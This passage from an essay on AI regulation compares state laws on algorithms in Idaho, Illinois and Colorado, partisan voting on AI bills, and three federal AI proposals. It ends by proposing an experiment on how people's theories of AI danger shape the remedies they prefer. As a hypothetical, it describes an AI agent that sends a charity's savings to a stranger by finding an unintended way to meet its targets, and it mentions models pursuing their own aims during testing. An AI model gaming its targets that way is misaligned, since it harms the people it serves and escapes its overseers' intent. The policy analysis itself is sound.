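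Opponents questioned whether the problem was real. One representative denied that the programs considered race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, said the existing bail system's unfairness to people without money mattered more than "a theoretical potential problem" with algorithms. He called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Some people also doubted that anyone could carry out the required tests.

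The sponsor, a Republican representative named Chaney, then said his main concern was that nobody could know how much weight a program gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, he offered to amend it. The provision that survived gave the public access to the documents behind the programs, with no exception for trade secrets. It also helped that a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and some opponents became interested. The danger now seemed to be that the government made decisions nobody could inspect, rather than a problem specific to bail or race.

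The remedy changed along with the problem, but this does little to support the claim, because nobody in the hearings seems to have changed their mind about what was wrong with the programs. The supporters changed their argument because the first one was losing. Jeff Clayton, head of the bail insurers' trade group, wanted limits on the programs in either case, and told legislators they should at least require transparency, whether or not anyone could solve racial bias.

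### Illinois and Colorado

The other bills in the study show whether Idaho was typical:

| Law | Problem in the debate | Remedy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Bias, then secrecy | Public access to documents | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Privacy and transparency in video job interviews | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Racial bias in hiring | Employers report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
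| Colorado, 2021 | Racial discrimination in insurance | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Several, including racial discrimination by facial recognition | Pause on new purchases by police and schools, working group, interim rules | Republicans split |

In Illinois, the remedy again matched the problem. Employers who used AI to review video interviews had to tell applicants and get their consent, which makes sense if the danger is that a machine secretly judges people. Consent does little about bias, because an applicant can agree to a biased program without knowing it. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, objected that notice alone might give employers cover to use these systems. Two years later, the legislature added a rule for employers who relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person. They had to report the race and ethnicity of the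 people they interviewed and hired, which anyone looking for bias would need to know.

The Illinois duty carried no penalties, and a Republican supporter, Representative Wheeler, described it as "dipping our toe in the water". Some Republicans still thought it too burdensome for small businesses. They were objecting to the remedy, and could have done so whatever they thought about bias.

The Colorado laws fit the claim less well. Racial discrimination came up in both debates, but the remedies were very different. The weaker law passed on a party-line vote, and some of the Republicans who opposed it later supported the stronger one.

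Jacobson and colleagues explain this mostly by who took part. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against the insurance bill or asked for radical changes, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of limits on facial recognition, and a representative of the state's police chiefs encouraged a pause. The only witnesses against the facial recognition bill came from a security industry group and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying.

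But the theory of the danger may have changed too. The insurance bill treated private companies as the source of harm, while the facial recognition bill treated the government as the source. A Republican who distrusts government could oppose the first and support the second without contradiction. Two bills are too few to show how much of the difference was due to lobbying and how much to whom legislators were willing to blame.

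### Party and lobbying as the real cause

The rival reading is that legislators choose a remedy because of party loyalty and lobbying, then look for a problem that fits it. Voting records give this reading some support. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, analysed more than 1,700 votes by state legislators on AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI. Votes on other AI bills, most of which aimed at economic development, showed no clear party pattern. By 2022 the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on all subjects.

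Votes on AI bills look much like votes on other consumer protection, which suggests that legislators don't choose remedies by working out what causes the harm. If they did, the two parties would be unlikely to disagree so consistently about whether companies are to blame. But each party also has a long-standing theory of why companies do harm, which its members may sincerely apply to AI. Votes alone don't show whether legislators believe the theory or adopt it because it supports a remedy they already prefer.

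The Idaho case is the best evidence against the strong version of the rival reading. If the stated problem only served to justify a remedy they already wanted, the bail insurers and their allies could have changed their argument and kept the remedy. But once they had redefined the problem as secrecy, they could hardly defend a test for bias. They had to give up the requirement to prove fairness, which might have kept many programs out of the courts, and accept a requirement for public access, which lets courts go on using them.

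The state laws suggest that party and lobbying had more influence on how strong a remedy could be and whether it passed, while the problem legislators agreed on had more influence on the kind of remedy. The remedy was consent for privacy, open documents for secrecy and figures on race for discrimination. But all five bills became law, so we can't tell from them how often disagreement about the cause prevents legislators from agreeing on anything. People may also remember the problem a bill was meant to solve after its remedy has been removed. Parinandi and colleagues, for example, describe Idaho's law as a ban on algorithmic bias, although the legislature took that ban out.

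### Three federal proposals

The three main AI proposals before Congress in December 2026 imply different sources of danger but contain many of the same measures. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

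Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards but would still let the government stop a model. This approach makes sense if officials can recognise a dangerous system more easily than they can write rules for a safe one, which is nearly the opposite of the rule-list view.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This requirement suits the bad-actors view better than the Frankenstein view, though it sounds like a response to the latter. Fraudsters and terrorists get access to a model when it is released, so that is the right moment for a check if they are the danger. But a model that pursues its own aims could do damage earlier, during the company's own tests.

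The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, follows the argument about unintended aims most closely. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay if its assumptions about the danger are right.

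Liability for unintended actions doesn't fit any of the four folk theories neatly. Someone with the bad-actors view would look for a culprit, but nobody meant any harm. Someone with the rule-list view would fault the developer for a missing rule, but a developer could be liable under this draft even if nobody could have written the rule in advance. Someone with the Frankenstein view would find compensation useless after a catastrophe. The never-a-person view comes closest, since it makes a company pay for what a machine does, but the draft also assumes that a model, unlike a hammer, can act in ways its makers did not intend.

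Outside evaluation fits the four theories no better. It is a sensible remedy only if a system's builders can't predict its behavior from its design. That is true of models that learn from data, but none of the theories includes this idea.

These remedies may therefore have a political advantage. A voter who fears terrorists and a voter who fears the machine can both support an evaluation, because each expects it to find what they fear. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, makes little sense to someone who thinks AI is a neutral tool. A theory of the danger probably matters most for remedies like this ban, which only one theory can justify.

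### An experiment that could settle it

A proper test would keep the harm the same and change only the cause. Suppose participants read that an AI agent has sent a charity's savings to a stranger. One group learns that the developers forgot a rule about large payments. Another learns that the agent found an unintended way to meet its targets. A third learns that an employee told the agent to steal the money, and a fourth that the developer blames the agent and refuses to pay. None of the texts mentions a remedy.

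Researchers would first ask participants an open question about what the government should do, then have them choose between remedies such as compulsory rules, a ban, prison sentences and liability. If people's theory of the danger decides which remedy they want, the groups should choose differently. If most people in every group want the same remedy, the harm matters more to their choice than its cause.

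To test the rival reading, the researchers would also tell half of each group which party supports each remedy. They would assign the parties at random, so a Republican might read that Republicans want liability or that they want prison sentences. If people followed their party regardless of what had happened to the charity's money, the theory of the danger would matter much less than claimed. The researchers should ask again a month later, because an effect that disappears within weeks is unlikely to influence an election.

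Legislators would need a different test, since few of them answer surveys. Researchers can randomly vary what legislators' offices receive, as they did in the experiment that involved emailing thousands of state legislators. In a new version, they could send different explanations of the same incident and record which bills the recipients later sponsored. They could also collect bills whose original justification collapsed in committee, as it did in Idaho, whether or not the bills later passed. If sponsors usually kept the remedy and found a new problem to justify it, they probably chose the remedy before the original problem.
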